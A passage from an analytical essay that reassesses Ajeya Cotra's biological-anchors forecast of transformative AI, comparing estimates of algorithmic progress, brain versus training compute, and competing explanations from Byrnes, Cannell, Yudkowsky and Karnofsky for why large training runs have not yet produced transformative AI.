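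Later estimates of algorithmic progress have mostly been higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many different tests on a single scale and found faster progress than earlier work, though the results were broadly consistent. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed tenfold a year, including later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell.

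Ho himself found the high numbers suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. The two designs are not nearly different enough to explain a gain that large. He thought that better training data explained much of the gain and that some of the remainder depended on scale.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

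Suppose a new design halves the compute a small model needs but cuts the compute a large model needs by a factor of 100. Someone who compares a small old model with a large new one will see enormous progress, even though a developer who can afford only small models only halves its compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular algorithmic improvements. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlap. After allowing for changes they couldn't test, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas the method used by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over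 the decade.

The big exception was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the scale of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain. The move to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when researchers realised that they had been making models too large for the amount of data, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

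Ho pointed out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. The exact numbers may well be wrong, but the direction of the result matters for the lifetime argument because GPT-3 was already a Transformer. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a factor of only about 9.5 for everything else, including some changes made before 2020.

Byrnes reached a similar figure by a different route in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, changes to the core learning algorithm had saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for about $73, when training GPT-2 in 2019 had cost about $43,000. His rough division of the 600-fold saving was:

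- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from making better use of the chips
- 8-fold from better training text

Only the algorithms and the text reduce the FLOP required, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes stressed that he was no expert and that the division was a guess, but it shows how a large fall in cost can include only modest progress in learning.

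| Estimate | Annual gain | Gain if it lasted six years |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 1.3-fold | 5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 729-fold |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI, all training | 10-fold | 1 million-fold |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 47 billion-fold |

The last number is absurd as a comparison between 2020 and 2026, and nobody has proposed it as one. Others can catch up with a recent model very quickly, partly because they can learn from its output, but that rate need not last.

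The rate used changes how much the record counts against Cotra's lifetime hypothesis. Replacing threefold with tenfold in the simplified calculation would raise the share removed from 88.5% to about 97%. Byrnes's 30% a year seems most suitable for a question about learning algorithms alone, while a higher rate seems better for a question about everything developers can now do with a FLOP.

### Whether better algorithms save data

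Ho and colleagues tried to separate gains in data efficiency from gains in parameter efficiency. They attributed about 17% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to using data better, 2% to using parameters better, and the rest to more compute, in the form of larger models and more text. At face value, algorithmic progress has mostly improved data efficiency.

There are two good reasons to doubt that. Their method couldn't distinguish between an algorithm learning more from the same text and a developer choosing better text. Ho also wrote in 2026 that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, attributing most of the progress to parameters. The estimate for compute as a whole was more stable.

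Some of the best-known improvements saved compute by using more data. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla raised the recommended ratio to about 20, and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 40. A developer who follows the Chinchilla recommendation gets a better model for the same compute, but the model needs more text to reach a given level of skill, which makes it less like a human learner.

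Until recently, researchers had little reason to make pretraining use less data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) notes that modern pretraining has been short of compute from its beginnings, so researchers looked for methods that saved compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows only 3%. If those rates continue, saving data will become far more valuable, and past progress in data efficiency may be a poor guide to how quickly researchers can improve it.

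### Why no single ratio exists

It would be convenient to have one number for how much less efficient machines are than people. For a single skill and a single resource, the definition is simple:

efficiency gap = what a machine needs to acquire the skill ÷ what a person needs

The gap varies enormously by skill. For some kinds of grammar, a model trained on 100 million words does about as well as one trained on trillions, so the gap in data might be small. For learning from examples in a prompt, the gap is at least tenfold. For other skills, no ratio can be calculated because either humans or models never acquire them. No person could learn everything Llama has learned about chemistry, law and dozens of programming languages, since reading its training text would take 5,000 lifetimes without sleep. No existing language model gets steadily better at a particular job over several months, as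 nearly every new employee does, unless someone trains it further.

The size of the gap also depends on which resource is measured. Olin-Ammentorp estimated that a brain uses about 6 joules per spoken word, dividing its 20 watts by a normal rate of speech. Language models on modern chips use less energy per word if the chips serve many users at once. But people still use far less energy to learn. Olin-Ammentorp also estimated that 25 years of human life, counting the whole body, takes about as much energy as training a model of just 10 billion parameters. A model can also need thousands of times as many words as a person to learn to write.

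Even the ratio of total training compute to human lifetime compute doesn't compare learners with the same skills. Grok 4 used 500 lifetimes of compute to learn about far more subjects than any person does, and it still lacked abilities that most people have. Measuring efficiency this way would require training a model to know and do only what one ordinary adult can, and nobody has done that with any amount of compute.

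## Competing explanations of the shortfall

People disagree about why training runs that exceeded human lifetime compute have not produced transformative AI. Steven Byrnes thinks brains learn by a method that nobody has discovered. Cotra's main hypotheses imply that existing models are too small or have had the wrong kind of experience. Others attribute the shortfall to what evolution built into the brain before birth. Jacob Cannell doubts that there is much of a shortfall to explain. All four views are consistent with the failure of early runs such as PaLM and GPT-4 to produce transformative AI. The progress of 2025 and 2026 is more informative and mostly suggests that earlier models lacked the right kind of practice.

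### A missing learning algorithm

Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, rested his case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* on four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it is a learning algorithm.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, not just another way of wiring one up.
3. People could understand the algorithm, but so far nobody does.
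4. Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, and nobody will have built such AI by another route first.

Byrnes offered no evidence for these assumptions in 2021, but if they are true, every run in the record tested some other algorithm, and no number of failures would show that 10^24 FLOP is too little. Cotra had argued that if training transformative AI were so cheap, some company would already have done it. Byrnes replied that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. This is a good answer if assumption 3 holds, because Cotra's argument only covers methods that companies had or could soon develop.

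He thought there was at least a 25% chance that, once researchers understood the algorithm, they would need less than ten years to turn it into transformative AI, and that a training run would cost under $10 million. Neural networks took seven years to get from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, to GPT-2. A new method might take three to six years, since developers could reuse the chips and much of the expertise. AlphaStar's run lasted 14 days, so a run ten times larger at the same speed would take 140 days.

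Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by arguing that the algorithm exists. He regards the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a single learning algorithm that starts more or less random and repeats the same basic unit about 100 million times. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people still invented farming, computers and rockets. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Using PaLM as the reference, that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or one four-hundredth of the lifetime figure.

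One objection is that someone should have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely wait years for a sudden breakthrough, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a $1 million prize, and adds that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated. The long wait for a proof supports him, as does how much Anthropic could shorten the proof afterwards. But a language model helped to find it, which is awkward for Byrnes because he expects language models to do worst in unfamiliar territory.

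Byrnes thinks there are things language models will never do, however much compute developers add, such as starting a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. In early 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he used to say such models would "plateau" but that this was the wrong word, since chess programs keep improving at chess. He also said that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he probably would not have expected models to become so powerful.

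The correction makes his position more accurate but harder to test, because a model can now break record after record without contradicting it. The brain proves only that some algorithm can do what people do, which leaves open whether a Transformer could.

### Models too small, or trained on the wrong experience

Cotra put most of her weight on ordinary neural networks that were far larger than any in existence. Cotra worked out how many parameters a transformative model would have as follows:

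1. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it produces an output.
2. The model would need to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second, judging by how fast people speak, read and react, and how often synapses fire.
3. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she settled on about 30.
4. She expected the model to run at 10^16 FLOP/s, and 10^16 ÷ 30 is about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

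Llama 3.1 405B has about one 750th as many. According to a reader's comment on Cotra's later update, her report implies that a model this size needs about 22 trillion lessons. If each lesson takes half a minute of experience, training takes

10^16 FLOP/s × 30 seconds × 2.2 × 10^13 lessons = 6.6 × 10^30 FLOP

which is close to her short-horizon median of 10^31. By this reckoning the largest runs of 2026 were thousands of times too small in raw compute, and nobody should be surprised that they fell short.

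The half-minute is the horizon length. Cotra thought a transformative model might need a horizon length of years, because natural selection tuned some human abilities over whole generations.

Cotra also expected models with short horizons to be useful long before that. In 2020 she thought they could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the paid work people do, including customer service, assistants' work and routine programming. She suggested improving programming models with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for writing code that ran and passed tests. Developers later used a very similar method, so she deserves credit for predicting useful models that weren't transformative.

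The case for very long horizons has weakened. The delay before feedback can vary by up to eight orders of magnitude, from under a second for balancing a pole to months or years for running a company. But *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that a developer can do most of the training on short tasks and use only a little experience of the long one. In a 2023 experiment on handwritten digits, the number of examples a network needed was a fixed amount plus a term proportional to the horizon, so doubling the horizon less than doubled the total. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, partly because short-horizon training might be enough.

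METR's time horizons measure how long a task takes a person, not how much experience a model needs to get useful feedback, so they don't settle the matter. Alexander used METR's results in Astral Codex Ten to rule out Cotra's shortest horizons, arguing that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. That doesn't follow, because her short-horizon hypothesis is about a brain-sized model trained with 10^31 FLOP, and nobody has trained one.

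METR's results show that a model can learn to do a task from lessons much shorter than the task itself. If each lesson had to last 27 hours, the formula above would put the training compute for a brain-sized model at about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. Much smaller models, trained with around 10^27 FLOP or less, now complete 27-hour tasks half the time.

Most of those tasks are in software, though, where developers can get feedback every few minutes by running tests, even on a long project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast that by the end of the year models would have a 50% success rate on programming tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It expected a 90% success rate only on tasks that take people hours or days. This fits a revised version of Cotra's explanation,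 in which the obstacle is slow feedback rather than task length.

Models may also have learned from the wrong kind of data. Cannell estimates that a person's senses deliver about a million bits a second after compression, or 10^15 bits by the early thirties. At 10 to 20 bits per token, Llama's 15 trillion tokens contain 1.5 to 3 × 10^14 bits. By these figures, a person takes in several times as much information as Llama did, though far fewer words, and some of what makes people quick to learn from words may come from years of seeing and handling things. In the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cannell accepted this as part of the answer but thought Helen Keller's life showed its limits. Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child and still became an author, though she could learn a great deal by touch.

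### A head start from evolution

A count that begins at birth leaves out what evolution contributed to the newborn brain. In the same discussion, a reader compared that brain to a pretrained network, with evolution as the pretraining run. On this view, a machine that starts from random numbers also has to learn what a baby inherits, so it should need more than 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's anchor for all of evolution is 10^41 FLOP.

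Cannell objected that the genome is too small to contain much knowledge. Its three billion letters carry two bits each, or about 6 × 10^9 bits in total, and many of those bits describe how to build cells of every kind. He puts the capacity of an adult's synapses at about 10^15 bits. The genome could therefore specify less than one part in 100,000 of what the brain stores, and experience has to supply the rest.

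This argument is convincing about knowledge but much less so about learning methods. A genome needs few bits to specify how synapses change, what a baby finds rewarding, or the order in which brain regions mature. Similarly, the Transformer can be described in a few pages, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching to it made training hundreds of times more efficient at 2023 scale.

If the head start babies inherit is mainly knowledge, pretraining should give a model something equivalent, and the model should then learn new things about as fast as a person. Models do this with small tasks explained in a prompt, but not with a job that takes months to learn. If the head start is mainly a better way of learning, this explanation is almost the same as Byrnes's, and evolution is how the brain got the missing algorithm.

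The head start that evolution gave humans is also a poor basis for a forecast, since it is consistent with any compute requirement between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. The requirement could be even higher. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* objects that nobody knows how to define a set of possible designs that contains a good enough one and that a computer could search efficiently. A developer could use as much compute as evolution did and still fail because it searched the wrong set of designs.

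### Compute as the main predictor

Cannell argued in 2022 that the abilities of the best learning systems, both brains and machines, depend mostly on one product:

net training compute = operations per step × number of steps

The rule applies only to systems with a flexible, efficient design and enough data for their size. To support it, he put brains and neural networks on the same scale:

| Operations | Brains | Neural networks |
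|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | roundworm | |
| 10^14 | | a reader of handwritten digits |
| 4 × 10^15 | | DQN, which plays Atari games |
| 10^17 to 10^18 | honey bee (10^17) | AlexNet (5 × 10^17) |
| 10^19 to 10^20 | lizard (10^19) | Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech (4 × 10^19) |
| 10^20 to 10^22 | monkey visual cortex (10^21), cat (2 × 10^21) | AlphaGo (5 × 10^20), the image model CLIP (10^21) |
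| 10^22 to 10^23 | raven (2 × 10^22) | VPT, which plays Minecraft (5 × 10^22) |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23), Chinchilla (6 × 10^23) |
| 10^24 | human language areas | |
| 10^25 | whole human brain | |

He used this and the growth of compute to forecast that AI would become about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. He expected human-level vision or language earlier, within about three years of 2024.

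The language forecast has done well. The main forecast has six years left but already faces some difficulty. GPT-4 used about twice Cannell's figure for the human brain, Grok-3 used 46 times and GPT-6 Astra perhaps 90 times, yet leading models in November 2026 still couldn't do any of the tasks in Epoch AI's test to the standard of an employee. Cannell allowed for an error of about a factor of ten in the brain figure, and expected the chance of success to rise gradually as compute increased beyond it. If several developers pass 10^27 FLOP and still fall short, that allowance will no longer explain the shortfall.

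His brain figure is also less certain than it looks in the table. In a comment the same year, he put a 30-year-old's total at about 10^23, a hundred times lower. Most synapses are silent at any moment, and the two estimates differ in how he converts the roughly 10^14 synaptic events that do occur each second into computer operations. The lower estimate counts them as equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the higher one as 10^16 FLOP/s.

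The comparisons of ability are even looser. Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans, but revised the claim after an organiser of a Minecraft competition objected. Other readers doubted that any program had a cat's general intelligence. The requirement for an efficient design can also excuse almost any failure. Cannell lists the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing. Excluding them is fair because nobody designed them to learn, but a defender could exclude a disappointing language model on similar grounds.

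Compute is also a poor guide to how the newest models rank. Grok 4 was not clearly better than rivals trained with less, and some of Anthropic's most advanced models of 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP. Cannell could reply that a factor of five is noise in a pattern that covers 14 orders of magnitude. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less useful for judging whether the next tenfold increase will be enough.

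Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than it first appears. Like Byrnes, Cannell believes that brains have better algorithms than current networks. But he expects researchers to catch up soon after they have enough hardware, because ideas are easy to come up with but take a lot of compute to test. Both cite how little evolution changed the brain after humans and chimpanzees separated. Byrnes concludes that the brain's algorithm is simple, while Cannell concludes that a human brain is a standard primate brain made larger. Both could be right, but this comparison between humans and apes is weak evidence about how ape brains differ from Transformers.

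### What the gains of 2025 and 2026 favour

OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the best models reached 27 hours on METR's harder tasks in November 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the earlier growth to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger reasoning and better tool use. None of these improvements required a new kind of learning system. Alexander could find only one recent break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and he didn't consider it a new paradigm.

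Reinforcement learning with checkable answers produced much of the gain in capability. According to a comment under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, it made models far better than GPT-3 and GPT-4 at advanced mathematics, programming and using tools independently. It also helped OpenAI improve on its earlier models with GPT-5 without a larger pretraining run.

Models that had only read about solving problems improved enormously once developers made them practise. This is good evidence for the "wrong experience" part of the second explanation, and it counts against the idea that a model needs a brain-sized network or lessons that last for days to complete useful long projects.

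Cannell's theory also gets some support, because familiar methods kept working as compute passed his estimate for the brain. But the progress depended heavily on the kind of training as well as the amount. The two are hard to separate, because some improvements, such as the Transformer, save more compute at larger scales.

Byrnes's explanation has become less convincing, as he partly conceded when he said that the models' power would have surprised him. Epoch AI's tests still give it some support, because models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the main findings, which is roughly where he expected trouble. The models' gains are very weak evidence for or against the idea that evolution gave humans a head start, since both versions of that idea allow a machine to improve with more training.

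### The dispute over continual learning

Language models mostly lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, because their parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that after more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models, he thought they lacked fundamental abilities needed for humanlike work.

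Byrnes argues that letting a model keep notes can't replace changes to its parameters. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) he proposed an experiment. Train a model on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail, for three reasons:

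1. The subject is a pile of connected concepts. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to someone who hasn't understood matrix multiplication.
2. A Transformer passes text through a limited number of layers to produce each token, and within one pass the later layers can't send anything back to the earlier ones. It can therefore build only a few new concepts on top of each other.
3. The next pass starts again with the same parameters, so the textbook and the model's own notes are as unfamiliar as they were before.

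A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and she would start to understand pages that had made no sense to her at first.

The best objection in the discussion is to the third step. A model can write a simple explanation of a matrix, and as its early layers process that explanation, they store a representation of the idea in the KV cache for later passes to use. This could serve much the same purpose as changing the parameters. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to how it processes text. The critic admitted that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes answered that textbooks are already full of explanations and that a model's notes are only more text.

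The critic also argued that automating AI research may not require this kind of learning at all, a point that is harder to answer. Models already know statistics, programming and machine learning, and a lot of useful research might need hardly any new concepts.

Others prefer to let the parameters change. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network turns a document into a small adjustment to a language model's parameters, without the usual slow training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train on them, though he treats that as a separate question.

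Andrew Lampinen takes a middle position in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). Researchers used to worry most about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Larger, pretrained models forget much less, which makes it possible to train them in several stages. Lampinen finds that they are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, while a language model gets less help from its past learning than its enormous amount of training would suggest.

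Lampinen thinks notes, retrieval and occasional retraining might together be enough, with cost and technical difficulty as the main obstacles. Alternatively, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between the information in a model's prompt and the information in its parameters, a boundary with no equivalent in brains.

Letting a model update itself on the job wouldn't be enough if it learned slowly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined an assistant that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person. A task that a colleague could learn from 5 to 10 demonstrations would take the assistant 500 to 1,000.

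### An experiment that could separate them

Runs that exceed the lifetime figure without producing transformative AI provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations. Suppose Byrnes's explanation gave a 99% chance that GPT-4 would not be transformative, and Cannell's gave 90%. GPT-4's failure then raises the odds of Byrnes's explanation relative to Cannell's by a factor of only 1.1. A failed run of 10^27 FLOP is stronger evidence against Cannell's explanation. But it can't distinguish between a missing algorithm, a model that is too small, and a model that lacks evolution's head start, because all three explanations predicted failure with near certainty.

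An expanded version of Byrnes's linear algebra experiment could help test these explanations. A developer would train several models on data that excludes linear algebra, using between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and give some of them practice at learning other whole subjects from books. Each model would then study linear algebra for several weeks, once with fixed parameters and once with its parameters regularly updated from its own notes and exercises. University students would work through the same books, and the developer would count how many exercises each model and student needed before they could solve new problems.

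| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Missing algorithm | Models learn far more slowly than students even with updates, and more compute or practice barely helps |
| Too small, or wrong experience | Models catch up only when they are much larger, or after practice at learning whole subjects |
| Inherited knowledge | Well-pretrained models with updates learn about as fast as students, without special practice |
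| Compute as the main predictor | Learning improves steadily with training compute and approaches the students' level near 10^25 FLOP |

At $2 per chip-hour, the largest of these models would cost about $20 million, which any leading developer could afford. Byrnes noted in 2026 that nobody had run even his simpler version. The hard part would be removing linear algebra from the training text, because physics, statistics and computer graphics all use it, and cutting all of that material would weaken the models in other ways. It would be easier to use a narrower field, or one that mathematicians invented after the developer had collected the text.

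If a model learned the subject and extended it, Byrnes's claim about language models would be wrong. Failure by every model would be less conclusive, because a critic could still say that the developer had chosen a poor way of updating them.

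## What the record shows about forecasting from compute

Anyone who thought 10^24 FLOP was enough with existing algorithms should have expected transformative AI in the early 2020s, which was too early. Cotra's full report weighed six hypotheses and gave the lifetime hypothesis a small weight. Its median was about 2050, which now looks too late to many forecasters. In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He cited no survey, but Cotra has made her date ten years earlier, and Karnofsky has made his more than twenty years earlier.

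The early and late dates are wrong for different reasons, so the truth need not lie between them. The early date comes from a mistake about how much compute training takes, and the late one mostly from a mistake about how quickly effective compute would grow. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and Alexander puts its recent growth at 10.7-fold a year. That rate makes the lifetime hypothesis look worse, because effective compute, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, would have reached 10^27 FLOP, the middle of the hypothesis, by the end of 2023.

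### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that no calculation of this kind could work. In his view, the arrival date depends on three things:

1. how much computing power people have
2. how much they know about building AI
3. how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge

Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody knows how to graph the second, and the third is almost entirely unknown. The brain shows how much computation one evolved design uses, but a different design might use much more or much less.

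Yudkowsky's main historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec studied the retina, estimated that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and worked out when supercomputers would reach that speed. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec's hardware forecast was almost exactly right. Strong AI didn't arrive on schedule because nobody knew what to run on the machines.

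Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought machines would differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use electricity. The comparison goes too far, because researchers have measured how a model's errors fall as its training compute rises, and no such relationship holds for watts across different chips. But those measurements are all of artificial networks, so they don't show that a brain's total compute predicts how much a machine would need.

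He had a better argument about the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years. If that had also been true earlier, someone could have matched AlphaGo with 2006 methods and only 8 to 16 times as much compute. That is very hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were just starting to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports his argument because some inventions matter mainly by letting developers make good use of far more compute.

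Yudkowsky's doubts about existing methods have proved less accurate. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Models have since become far more capable than GPT-4. This is only a partial test of his guess, because nobody has trained a brain-sized model and much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning. Still, anyone who relied on that guess in 2021 would have badly underestimated progress over the next five years.

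Yudkowsky has mostly avoided giving dates. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion he started in December 2025, he said that "I don't know" was a better answer than a wrong one. Another participant objected that he had implied dates, for example by betting the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Yudkowsky had said the bet wasn't very serious. The participant estimated that Yudkowsky's implied dates will prove more accurate than Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone arrives before 2037, and less accurate if it arrives later.

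### Anchors as bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, defended Cotra's report while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that her calculation treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run in which a model learns the hardest human tasks by trial and error, and that almost certainly nobody would build it that way. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy and improve until some combination of them could automate much of science. He also conceded that compute was probably not the only serious obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model omits obvious influences on AI timelines.

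His defence was that the report could still show which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford nearly any seriously proposed training run by 2060, including runs for models ten times the size of a brain. They would have had 40 years to find cheaper methods. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he found reasonable |
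|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's argument that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. She expected her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI around 2025, because a few years is not long to assemble data and test a system, and to underestimate it around 2075, because researchers would probably have found a completely different path by then.

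An upper bound of this kind holds only if the compute-intensive route would work. Yudkowsky thought that assumption was probably false, and Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version of it was probably true. Familiar methods have kept improving since 2021, which favours Karnofsky's view but can't settle whether those methods can produce transformative AI.

In his essay, Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy objecting that if better methods will predictably make its date for AI too late, then the date must be a rough upper bound. He admitted that there was "some justice" in this. He revised his view, concluding that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AI will arrive and that, separately, he expected it sooner.

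In 2021, Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability by 2036 above 50%. In the 2025 discussion, he put his own above 50% by about 2031. This later view is awkward for his bounds, though an early arrival wouldn't contradict his claim about 2060, because an upper bound only limits how late something happens. But he had also used the anchors to argue against high confidence in early dates. They are badly suited to that, because even if one method would work with a great deal of compute, we can't infer how soon someone will find a method that needs less.

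The lifetime figure can't serve even as an upper bound, because 10^24 FLOP was not enough to produce transformative AI with any method people have tried. Karnofsky's argument depends on the largest anchors in the report and would be just as strong if Cotra had left out the lifetime anchor.

He wanted bounds for a practical reason, since he thought a 10 to 50% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work on AI risk, even without a precise date. This is a reasonable defence of Open Philanthropy's use of the report, but not of the 2050 median.

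### How the growth rate went wrong

In his retrospective, Alexander judges Cotra much less harshly than Yudkowsky did. He thinks she was right that progress would come from compute, and close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Her large mistake was assuming that algorithmic progress would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data suggest 200%, or a threefold gain.

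Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 image classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. This is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. Alexander argues that the test instead understated progress, since AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target with few gains left to find. Even the study's unadjusted rate would have been much too low. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her model.

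The blogger nostalgebraist had criticised the algorithm forecast for relying on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than forecast. He also objected that Cotra had used fixed numbers instead of ranges for rates like this one, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

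Alexander took his figures from John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 model against Epoch AI's data. The model extends Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up its own development. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that the model treats ability as rising continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. Alexander writes that Davidson's extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

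The published growth figures differ. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of raw compute, so one of these may be a mistake. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, Crox gives about 2.5-fold for the original model and 12-fold for the updated one. The actual growth of raw compute is easier to check. Going from GPT-3 to runs of about 10^27 FLOP in 2026 requires growth of a little under fourfold a year.

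The mistake about algorithms accounts for most of the total error whichever forecast figure is correct. On a logarithmic scale, its share is about three quarters if the forecast was 3.6-fold and included a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, and a little over half if the forecast was 2.5-fold.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to transformative AI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing that distance by each growth rate gives a rough date:

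| Growth in effective compute | Source of the rate | Years to grow by 10^12 | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | Crox, for the original model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander, for the forecasts | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Alexander, for recent years | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | Crox, for recent years | 11 | 2031 |

The real models are more complicated, but a change of this size in one growth rate is enough to move the date by a decade or two.

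Crox's corrected run of Davidson's model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035. According to the same post, the original predicted it around 2040. Besides assuming faster growth, Crox added an estimate of how much research and development AI could already automate. The 2030 date therefore doesn't show what Cotra's report would have predicted if only its rate of algorithmic progress had been corrected.

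The nearer dates also require growth to continue. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a training run in 2032 would use about 9 × 10^29 FLOP of raw compute, roughly 900 times as much as the largest run of 2026. That run would cost about $1.7 trillion at 2026 prices, or around $400 billion if computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed. Companies may decide not to spend that much, in which case the dates would be later unless algorithms improve even faster.

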